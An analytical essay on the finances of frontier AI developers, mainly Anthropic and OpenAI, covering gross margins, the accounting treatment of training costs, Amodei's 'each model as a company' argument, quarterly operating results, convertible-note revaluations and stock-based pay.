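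Before the filing, Zitron reported in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that Anthropic spent well over 100% of its revenue on Amazon's cloud alone. The prospectus makes this credible for 2025, when total compute spending was 172% of revenue over the first nine months. But a cloud bill covers both training and serving models, so we can't conclude from it that Anthropic lost money on its customers. Compute spending also fell relative to revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while compute spending was 300% higher.

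His broader claim, that every AI service charges less than its computing costs, is wrong for Anthropic on average, even if the company's division of its compute is inaccurate. The claim also looks weak when sales are split by type. Kahn reports that $13.1 billion of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use. Subtracting the entire $8.945 billion compute bill, including training, would leave 32% of that revenue. Rolfes had guessed in June that heavy pay-per-use customers might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%.

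The evidence that subscriptions cover their serving costs is weaker. They brought in the other $3.2 billion, more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic says it spent on serving everyone. By the company's own accounts, then, subscribers as a group paid at least what they cost to serve, though some heavy users surely didn't. A large enough error in how the company divides compute between serving and other uses would reverse that result. If serving really cost $7 billion and half of that went on subscribers, Anthropic would have lost money on them.

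Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's margin when it sets prices, now that the figures are public. Anthropic could cut its own prices substantially and still have a high gross margin. If its prices in the first half of 2026 had been 20% lower and customers had used no more, the margin would have been 82%, and at half the price it would have been 71%. But at half the price, revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute.

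## Whether training new models is a running cost or an investment

Anthropic's 85% gross margin leaves out research, which cost about $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, four times as much as serving customers. If research is a running cost, like rent, the company came close to breaking even. If it is an investment, like a new factory, Anthropic has a very profitable business and spends most of the profit on expanding it.

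### How accountants treat a model

American accounting has no standard written for AI, according to Crowe's *How to account for AI spend under U.S. GAAP*, so companies apply older rules on research and software. A company that sells software as a product must record all the costs of developing it as research expenses until it has shown that the product is technically feasible, according to the accounting firm EisnerAmper. Developers usually reach that point only when the software is nearly finished, so they expense most of the cost immediately, according to the Deloitte website IAS Plus.

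A model that customers use over the internet comes under a less strict rule, for software that a company keeps for its own use. According to CBIZ, another accounting firm, the company has to expense early exploration but can record some later development work as an asset. Under a revision of the rule, companies must consider whether the software has novel or unproven features, and almost every frontier model has some. OpenAI's research expense of $19 billion for 2025 suggests that it expenses most of its training costs immediately.

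An economist would charge the cost of training a model to the years in which the model earns money. Orrin, the invented company, spent $3 billion on training compute this year and made an operating loss of $2 billion. Suppose it spent $1 billion last year on the model it now sells, and that each model sells for one year. If Orrin matched each model's cost to its sales, it would charge $1 billion this year instead of $3 billion and break even. It would charge the $3 billion next year.

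Treating training as an investment makes any company with a growing training budget look more profitable. It also requires guessing how long the model will sell. If a rival took Orrin's customers after four months, Orrin would have to write off any training cost it had not yet expensed.

OpenAI has treated part of its spending as an investment. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI companies, documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion of training compute for the year and another $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years".

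### Each model as a company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the economist's case for treating training as an investment in August 2025 on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. He suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a new model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the next one.

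| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($ billion) | Cost of training the next model ($ billion) | Company's result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 |

Both released models earned twice what they cost, yet the company loses more every year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, Amodei said on another podcast that year, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." He added that serving models was "already fairly profitable" and that the cost of staff and buildings was not decisive.

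Amodei described two ways the growth could end. Training budgets may become too large to grow further. If the $10 billion model earned $20 billion in 2026 and its successor also cost $10 billion, the company would make $10 billion that year, more than all its earlier losses. Alternatively, models may stop getting better. If the $10 billion model turned out no better than the previous one and sales stayed at $2 billion a year, the company would need more than four years of sales to recover the $8.9 billion it had lost, even if serving the model cost nothing. In the interview that The Decoder reported, he put the chance that progress would stall within two years at 20% to 25%.

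### What the argument needs

Amodei called his example a cartoon, and it leaves out the cost of serving. A model that costs $1 to train and brings in $2 recovers its training cost only if serving it costs less than $1. At the 40% gross margin that Anthropic reportedly had in 2025, the model would earn 80 cents of gross profit, 20 cents short of its training cost. At 85%, it would earn $1.70.

A model also has to earn back its training cost before customers move on to another. If the $1.70 comes in evenly over a year, the model repays that cost in seven months, but a model that customers abandon after four months has earned only 57 cents. Collison suggested on the podcast that models earn back their training cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei declined to make specific claims and said only that the business looked very viable when considered model by model.

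For a company to break even, the gross profit from each model has to cover the cost of training the next. A model whose gross profit is three times its training cost can therefore fund a successor that costs three times as much to train, but not one that costs ten times as much. Amodei gave a hypothetical example with nearly those numbers in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, a model cost $1 billion to train, then brought in $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to serve, while its successor cost $10 billion to train. He also said that compute was growing about threefold a year. If the successor had cost $3 billion, the hypothetical company would have broken even before paying salaries.

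Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Amodei expects the growth to slow because compute can't triple every year for long, even if AI raises economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, as he thinks it might. He also expects diminishing returns. If a company spending $100 billion a year on compute raised research's share from 50% to 70%, its next model would be only 1.4 times larger, and he thinks the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that even a slightly better model could be worth a great deal if AI becomes as capable as Amodei predicts. This is a good objection because Amodei also said it was hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030, and a company that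 believes this has a strong reason to keep increasing its research.

Once growth slows, Amodei's condition for profit is that research's share of compute must be smaller than the gross margin, with serving compute as the only cost of revenue. In his example, a company pays $100 billion for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The gross margin is 67%, so the company would stay profitable until research took two-thirds of the compute. In the first half of 2026, nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's compute bill went to research, its margin was 85%, and revenue covered the whole bill. In 2025, OpenAI booked just over 60% of its Microsoft bill as research, but its margin was 43% and revenue did not cover the bill.

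According to Amodei, a company can't simply choose how to split its compute between customers and research. It orders compute well ahead, customers use as much as they want, and research gets the rest. Higher demand than expected therefore produces a profit and leaves less compute for research, while lower demand produces a loss and leaves more. Consistent with this, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2026 to 15% in the third as revenue growth slowed, according to Sacra.

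### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to check the model-by-model argument using GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish the revenue or cost of individual models, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, including older models and all ChatGPT subscriptions. They relied on press reports about OpenAI's finances and revised their estimates in March 2026 after getting new information.

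| GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Serving, including free users | 4 |
| Staff, excluding research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administration | 0.2 |
| Research in the four months before launch | 5 |

OpenAI's gross margin was about 30% (likely range 25% to 45%). After staff, marketing and administration, the margin was about −5% (−30% to 10%), so OpenAI was near break-even before research spending. These figures leave out the share of revenue, reportedly about 20%, that OpenAI owed Microsoft, which Sevilla and colleagues regard as a division of profits. If it counts as a cost, the loss grows to about $1.5 billion.

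To estimate the research cost, they assumed that work on GPT-5 began only after OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between then and August. It made about $2 billion in gross profit while GPT-5 was its leading model, which covered 40% of that cost before GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5. At that rate, covering the full cost would have taken ten months.

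The staff and marketing figures are rough. Most of the $1 billion for staff is pay in shares, and Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40% of that pay to running the business because about 40% of compute went to serving. They say they are least sure about marketing. These figures affect the operating margin but not the separate 40% figure, which compares gross profit with research.

Serving free users reduces gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues estimate from a report by The Information that free users took 40% to 50% of serving compute in 2025. Without free users, and assuming that no paying customers left, gross profit would have been $3.6 billion to $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion.

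OpenAI's audited accounts also support the 40% figure, though they differ from the estimates behind it. Research in 2025 cost $19.2 billion, well above the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues assumed, but the gross margin was 43%. A third of the year's research cost is $6.4 billion. At a 43% margin, $6 billion yields $2.6 billion, which recovers 41% of that cost.

The study is weaker in how it links the research spending to GPT-5. The $5 billion is OpenAI's entire research spending for four months, some of which went to other products and to later models. The $6 billion of revenue also includes money from models that OpenAI had developed earlier. The study therefore compares the company's gross profit in one period with its research spending in the period before. This is a useful test of the company, but it can't show what one model cost or earned. Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude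 that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since it helped OpenAI attract customers and raise money, and some of the research will feed into later models.

Anthropic does far better on the same kind of comparison. It spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press figures that Epoch AI uses for the company's research compute, and made a gross profit of $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Even at its earlier 40% margin, it would have made $6.5 billion. Some of the profit came from models finished in 2026, so the 2025 spending didn't produce all of it. But the gross profit also exceeded the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research in the same six months, so by then it hardly needed Amodei's argument about delayed returns.

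### Final training runs and experiments

The cost of training a model depends heavily on what is counted. The final training run produces the version a company releases. Before that, the company does many smaller runs to test ideas, trains models it never releases, and creates training data.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research compute that went to final training runs at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

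| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations each published model needed and converted the total into dollars. They assumed that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their top speed in the main phase of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The result is sensitive to individual models. The video model Hailuo 02 makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without MiniMax's video models the company's share falls to 12.2%.

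The OpenAI figure is based on the 2024 investor documents, which included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had spread the cost of its research compute over two years, so that the $1 billion charge represented $2 billion of actual spending. If OpenAI had spread it over three years, total research compute would have been $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion that most of the compute went to something other than final runs.

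Amodei did not specify what his $100 million covered. If it covered only the final training run, and that run took a tenth of all research compute, as at OpenAI, his company would have spent $1 billion on research compute to earn $200 million. If it covered everything, the model made money as he described.

The same choice reverses the result for GPT-5. Its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 needed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which would cost about $130 million to $1.2 billion at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's $2 billion of gross profit would have covered GPT-5's final run even at the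 top of that range.

Counting only the final training run as the cost of a model is hard to defend, though. OpenAI could not have known how to train GPT-5 without the experiments, and the failed ones cost money too. But one experiment may help several models, so charging its full cost to the next release is also unfair. This problem goes away over several generations of models, because the company has to pay for every experiment out of the sales of some model. The full research budget is then the right cost to compare with gross profit.

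Rivals can avoid some of the cost of exploration by learning from publications and rumours, or by training their models on a leading model's output. Anthropic has said that MiniMax trained on Claude's output, collecting more than 13 million exchanges. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

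### If a company stopped training

Patel objected to Amodei that training the next model is a large part of what makes a company a frontier company. If Anthropic stopped, he said, "you'd make profit for two months" and then lose the margin, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei did not dispute this, and had already said that a company serving only its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. He expects spending on new models to level off, but he doesn't claim that a company could do without it.

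Leading products go out of date quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for four months, and Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably passed it within three months. In 2026 OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Sol in September and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. But a company can build several releases on one underlying model, so a new version number doesn't always mean a new investment. Sevilla and colleagues had to decide whether GPT-5.2 was really new, and treated it as new partly because its training data ran to a later date. A company can therefore earn money from the research behind a model for longer than it does from the product that first used it.

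Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence of what happens when a company's models fall behind. Its revenue growth slowed but was still 45% for the quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures. He blames the slowdown mainly on the models, writing that users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that AI use is lower in summer. However, Anthropic was still releasing new models, and a company that had stopped would fall further behind every month.

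Contracts would not keep many customers from leaving Anthropic, because customers can often cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. The company has been offering lower token prices to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

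Some customers would probably switch to a rival faster than others. Amodei told Collison that within two hours of the release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, some programmers had tried it in thousands of ways. He told Patel that large companies adopt the same tools many months later than startups, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve them. Those approvals would presumably slow a switch too. Rolfes estimates that half of a lead on benchmarks disappears in six to twelve months, and argues that the cost of switching lasts longer.

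Competition from open-weight models would limit how long a company could keep making money from an old model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough to run on a personal computer match the frontier in less than a year, so a company can't keep a market advantage without improving its models. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives an example from early 2026, when a small version of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen 3.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and cost $0.10 per million input tokens, against $3 for Claude. Benchmarks can exaggerate how close such models are, but a company that stopped training would gradually lose its lead, and its prices would fall towards those of the open models.

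Amodei thinks the leading companies can keep reasonable margins even when growth ends. He compares the industry to cloud computing, where the cost of entry limits the market to three or four sellers with moderate profits. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, and he has called open models a red herring, arguing that customers care only about quality. Patel answered that a seller's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so the companies would have to keep improving their models forever. Amodei's comparison explains why few new companies would build frontier models, but Patel's point still applies to an existing company that stops improving its models.

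Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long an AI company could stay profitable after it stopped research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's gross profit averaged $2.3 billion a month, and its costs other than serving and research averaged $0.8 billion. If it had stopped all research, it would at first have made about $1.5 billion a month. If its revenue then halved every six months while its gross margin stayed at 85%, the profits would end after nine months and total about $5.6 billion. If revenue halved every three months, they would end after four and a half months and total $2.8 billion.

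These sums hold only if Anthropic could also stop paying for its research chips, but it rents much of its capacity under long contracts. If it kept paying the $1.1 billion a month that research compute cost, and could not rent the chips to anyone else, it would start with a profit of $0.4 billion a month. If revenue halved every six months, that profit would be gone in less than two months, about as soon as Patel suggested. While chips are scarce, Anthropic could probably rent them to someone else, and the result would then fall between the two estimates.

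### What "profitable without training" shows

Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. The audited accounts for that year do not support his claim. Even excluding all research expenses, including researchers' pay, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion and other costs of $14.8 billion. Also excluding pay in shares might turn that loss into a small profit.

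The estimates for 2024 are closer to break-even, and they depend on which costs are excluded. Zitron's *Why everybody is losing money on AI* (2025) calculates that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion without the cost of training. Sevilla and colleagues find an operating margin of about zero, excluding research and stock-based pay. Part of the difference probably comes from research costs other than training, which Zitron appears to have included.

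For Anthropic, Altman's claim would have been true in the first half of 2026. Parekh gives its operating loss as $693 million, so without the $9.7 billion research expense it would have made about $9 billion. Customers therefore paid more than it cost to serve them and run the rest of the company. But Anthropic might not have been able to keep the $9 billion without that research, because some of it keeps customers from leaving.

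However, a company doesn't have to stop training to make a profit. With the same revenue, Anthropic would have broken even if it had spent 7% less on research, and customers would hardly have noticed the cut within six months. OpenAI could not have broken even in 2025 even by cutting all its research spending.

A more drastic choice would be to follow the leaders and copy what works. This can be much cheaper, as MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. But according to Epoch AI's figures, even with no spending on research compute, MiniMax would have lost about $119 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai would have lost about $102 million on revenue of $27 million in the first half of that year. Both companies are young, so their losses are weak evidence of how an established seller would fare if it chose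 to follow.

Patel's objection also assumes that only one company stops training new models. If investors cut off money to both OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, neither would gain on the other, and customers would have less reason to switch between them. But Google could still pay for new models out of its other profits, and open-weight developers could keep improving theirs while they had funding.

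## Operating profits and losses of the leading companies

Anthropic's revenue covered all the costs of its business, including research, in the second quarter of 2026 and fell slightly short in the third. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue in both quarters, even on a measure that excludes some costs.

The letter after each figure in the table below shows its source. F means the company filed the figure with a regulator or stock exchange, or that it was calculated from filed figures by simple arithmetic. A means leaked audited accounts, L means leaked unaudited figures, and E means an estimate calculated from a leaked profit margin.

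| $ billion | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half 2025 | 1.16 F | −2.1 F | – |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | 4.59 F | – | −5.2 L |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 4.73 F | −1.67 F | −0.6 F |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 11.56 F | 0.97 F | 2.2 F |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | 16.96 F | −0.57 F | 2.5 F |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.70 A | −8.78 A | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.07 A | −20.92 A | – |
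| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 5.7 L | – | – |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 6.7 L | – | −10.1 E |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | 10.0 L | – | −10.9 E |
| MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | 0.053 F | −0.261 F | – |
| Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 | 0.027 F | −0.285 F | – |

Anthropic's 2026 figures come from the prospectus it amended on 2 November. They are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but they deserve more trust than numbers shown privately to backers because investors can sue a company over false figures in a prospectus. The 2025 adjusted loss of $5.2 billion, which excludes interest, tax and depreciation, is a company projection from late that year. Epoch AI took it from The Information.

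The Financial Times independently verified the OpenAI accounts that Zitron obtained. The 2026 figures come only from newspaper reports of what OpenAI told investors. The Wall Street Journal saw margins of −150% and −109%, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that the dollar losses are those margins multiplied by revenue.

### Anthropic's swing from profit to loss

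Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but its costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. In the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

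The donation charge is enough to explain the swing. Anthropic describes it as non-cash, so the company presumably donates shares. Without the charge, its third-quarter operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion, or 8.4% of revenue. The second-quarter profit was also 8.4% of revenue, so if Anthropic recorded no large donation charge then, its underlying margin did not change.

The short-term compute explains why the margin didn't rise. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. Demand exceeded what it had booked, so it had to rent more at short notice and at a higher price. The $5 billion that Deutscher calls a "charge" was the whole rent for chips that Anthropic used during the quarter, not a one-off penalty, and most of it would have been due at ordinary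 prices too.

Anthropic has not published how much extra it paid. Compute rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, while the other costs in the adjusted result fell from 33% to 27%. The adjusted margin therefore fell from 19% to 15%. It would have risen to about 25% if compute had stayed at 48% of revenue.

The expensive compute may not go away soon. SpaceX, which also rents out data centres, reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That is close to Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic, Amended*. They don't claim that the two sums cover the same payments, but the sums probably overlap heavily. Anthropic's two SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026)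 in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

Anthropic says it will replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated data centres open, but it warned in the original prospectus that "our losses will continue" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

### The discount in May and June

In May, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, before share-based pay. Sceptics, including the newsletter Analytics Drift, attributed the profit to SpaceX's discount, which covered May and June, the first two months of the contract.

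Nobody has published the size of the reduction. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $2.5 billion for the two months, so a discount of 39% or more would account for all of the $974 million profit. A discount that large is quite possible. But SpaceX was still handing over the machines in those months, so Anthropic may have paid less partly because it had fewer chips to use.

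The third quarter is a better test because the reduced rate had ended. Excluding the donation charge, Anthropic earned the same margin as before, so it did not need the discount to cover its costs. Analytics Drift correctly predicted that compute would take a larger share of revenue from July.

Before deducting stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.2 billion, four times its May forecast. Revenue was about $0.7 billion higher than forecast, and costs were about $1 billion lower.

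### The $104 billion net loss

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its net loss was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment linked to its financing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The remaining $9 billion or so also came from outside operations, presumably from interest and other financing costs.

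The adjustment came from revaluing Anthropic's convertible notes as its shares became more valuable. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion on notes that will convert into 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $1 trillion. If the company's value doubles, the notes are worth $20 billion, and the company has to record a $10 billion loss. The loss reflects a real cost to the earlier shareholders, who gave up 1% of the company for half its current value, but it is unrelated to whether customers pay enough to cover the company's expenses.

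Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its large stake in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Anthropic's 2025 loss was also mostly an accounting charge, which made up $34 billion of the $42 billion total, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The remaining $8 billion covers the operating loss and all other items.

These charges should now stop, because a company no longer revalues notes once they have become shares. Mowshowitz argues that investors had effectively converted the notes by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic listed its shares in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Later net results should therefore be much closer to the operating results.

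### Cash

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. According to Tully, it spent only $482 million on equipment, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic took in this cash during a half-year in which it made an operating loss of $693 million. Pay in shares and non-cash donations account for about $2.3 billion of the $4.6 billion difference between the cash and the loss. The rest must come from items such as depreciation, interest on its savings, customers' advance payments and bills not yet due. Advance payments and unpaid bills help only once, because the company still has to deliver the service and settle the bills.

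Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so over its whole life it had used only about $10 billion to build a business that took in $17 billion in its latest quarter. Renting most of its chips helped by keeping equipment spending low. Tully notes that Anthropic has begun to buy some chips, which will reduce its free cash flow well before it affects the operating result.

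### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's costs rose from $12.5 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025, and its operating loss more than doubled, to $20.9 billion. Sales and marketing costs grew fastest, from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion.

In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an adjusted operating loss of about $10.1 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $10 billion and the loss to about $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI's adjusted loss for those six months was as large as its standard loss for all of 2025. The adjustment most likely leaves out pay in shares, so the standard loss for 2026 is probably even larger.

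OpenAI's costs have been falling relative to its revenue, though its losses in dollars support Zitron, who could not see from the 2025 accounts how the company would become profitable. It spent $3.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. On the adjusted measure, it spent $2.50 in the second quarter of 2026 and $2.09 in the third, even though it had cut its prices.

How soon OpenAI could close the gap between its revenue and its costs depends on how fast each grows. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue grew by 49% and its adjusted costs by about 25%. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would come close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2027, after losing about another $30 billion. That assumption is optimistic, because revenue had grown by only 18% the quarter before. If costs rose as fast as revenue, OpenAI's losses would keep growing.

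Anthropic was in a similar position in the first half of 2025, when it spent about $2.80 for each dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI did that year. Its costs have since grown enormously, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier. The two companies' current results therefore don't show that one always had a sound business and the other never did.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion and OpenAI's were about $20.9 billion, 45% more. Even with Anthropic's revenue, OpenAI would have lost almost $4 billion. The companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which affects their margins but not their losses in dollars, because each company includes the partner's share in both revenue and costs or in neither.

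### Why reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss differ

News reports have given OpenAI's loss for 2025 as $21 billion, $39 billion and $60 billion. All three figures appear in its audited accounts, and the table shows how they are related.

| OpenAI, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Change in value of convertible interests and warrants | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | +2.12 |
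| Net loss | −60.35 |
| Part belonging to other owners ("noncontrolling members capital") | +17.87 |
| Part belonging to other owners (redeemable interests) | +3.95 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −38.53 |

The $41.55 billion is the same kind of revaluation as Anthropic's, and OpenAI recorded it in the year it changed from a non-profit into a for-profit company. It covered warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and stakes that investors could convert into shares.

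The last steps divide the loss among owners. A parent company that controls a subsidiary with other owners reports the subsidiary's whole loss, then calculates the other owners' share. Zitron wrote that he did not know what the equivalent item in the 2024 accounts meant, and described it as a removal of costs. It is more likely to be this standard division, since OpenAI's parent was then a non-profit and outside investors owned stakes in the business below it. The division removes no costs, so $38.5 billion is not the whole business's loss.

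TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a fourth figure, a loss of about $8 billion without the revaluation, and calls it a better reflection of OpenAI's underlying operations. But removing the revaluation from the whole company's net loss leaves $18.8 billion. The $8 billion may be the loss left for OpenAI's own shareholders after removing their part of the revaluation. The operating loss, which doesn't include the revaluation, was $20.9 billion.

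### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese developers had much smaller losses in dollars but much larger losses relative to revenue. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, or $5.90 per dollar of revenue. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $27 million, or $11.60 per dollar. These spending totals, from Epoch AI, include stock-based pay and exclude financing costs and revaluations, so they are comparable with the American companies' standard operating results.

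Research compute was the largest cost for both MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's revenue barely covered its staff costs of $48 million. Z.ai's staff cost $72 million, almost three times its revenue. Both companies need far more customers before it matters much whether training pays for itself.

The Chinese companies' losses are also small enough for investors to fund for a long time. OpenAI spends $314 million in about a day and a half at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The Chinese figures date from 2025, however, and Anthropic's results over the following year show how quickly such figures go out of date.

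### SpaceX

SpaceX has owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, since February 2026. In the second quarter, it lost $541 million on revenue of $7.81 billion, according to Webrazzi's *SpaceX'in geliri Anthropic ve Google anlaşmalarıyla yüzde 92 arttı* (2026), a Turkish report that credits part of SpaceX's growth to renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Parekh's *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (2026) reports that SpaceX made its first profit as a public company in the third quarter, mainly because of its AI business.

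SpaceX's profit is weak evidence that Grok makes money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* that Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That implies total revenue of about $14.6 billion, $6.8 billion more than in the second quarter, and Anthropic's payments could explain most of the increase. SpaceX therefore earned much of its AI income by renting chips to one of Grok's rivals. Its profit shows that chips are in great demand, but a company can profit from renting out chips while losing money on its own model.

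### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta are very profitable overall, but none of them publishes an operating result for its AI models. They report results for broad business segments, and AI costs and revenue are spread across several segments.

Google's AI profits and losses are the hardest to separate from the rest of its business. When a search page shows a summary written by Google's Gemini model above the advertisements, the advertising revenue counts as search revenue, and nobody outside Google can tell how much of it the summary earned or lost. Google also builds its own AI chips. Gemini would look much more profitable if Google charged its model developers what the chips cost to make and run than if it charged them the price outside customers pay.

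Microsoft sells AI assistants inside its office software, often as part of a larger subscription, so the price of the AI depends partly on how Microsoft divides the subscription price. Its 2025 revenue also includes $17.2 billion from OpenAI, so judging the AI industry by Microsoft's cloud results would mean counting OpenAI's spending as a sign of the industry's success.

Meta uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and it gives its assistant away, so any benefit appears as advertising revenue. All three companies can afford to lose money on models for years, which matters to their competitors, but their accounts don't reveal whether they are.

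### Pay in shares

Anthropic's adjusted results leave out share-based pay and charitable contributions. These came to about $5.4 billion, or 16% of revenue, over the first nine months of 2026, and excluding them turned an operating loss of $1.3 billion into an adjusted profit of $4.1 billion. In the third quarter, the excluded costs other than donations were about $1.1 billion, most or all of it share-based pay. That is roughly $210,000 per employee, based on about 5,300 employees.

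The case for leaving out share-based pay is that it uses no cash, so the adjusted figure is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers. The recorded expense can also be misleading, because accountants normally base it on the value of the shares when the company grants them. Employees who received shares in 2024 may hold shares worth many times the recorded amount. And an investor who divides the company's value by a growing number of shares has already allowed for the dilution, so subtracting the expense as well would count the same cost twice.

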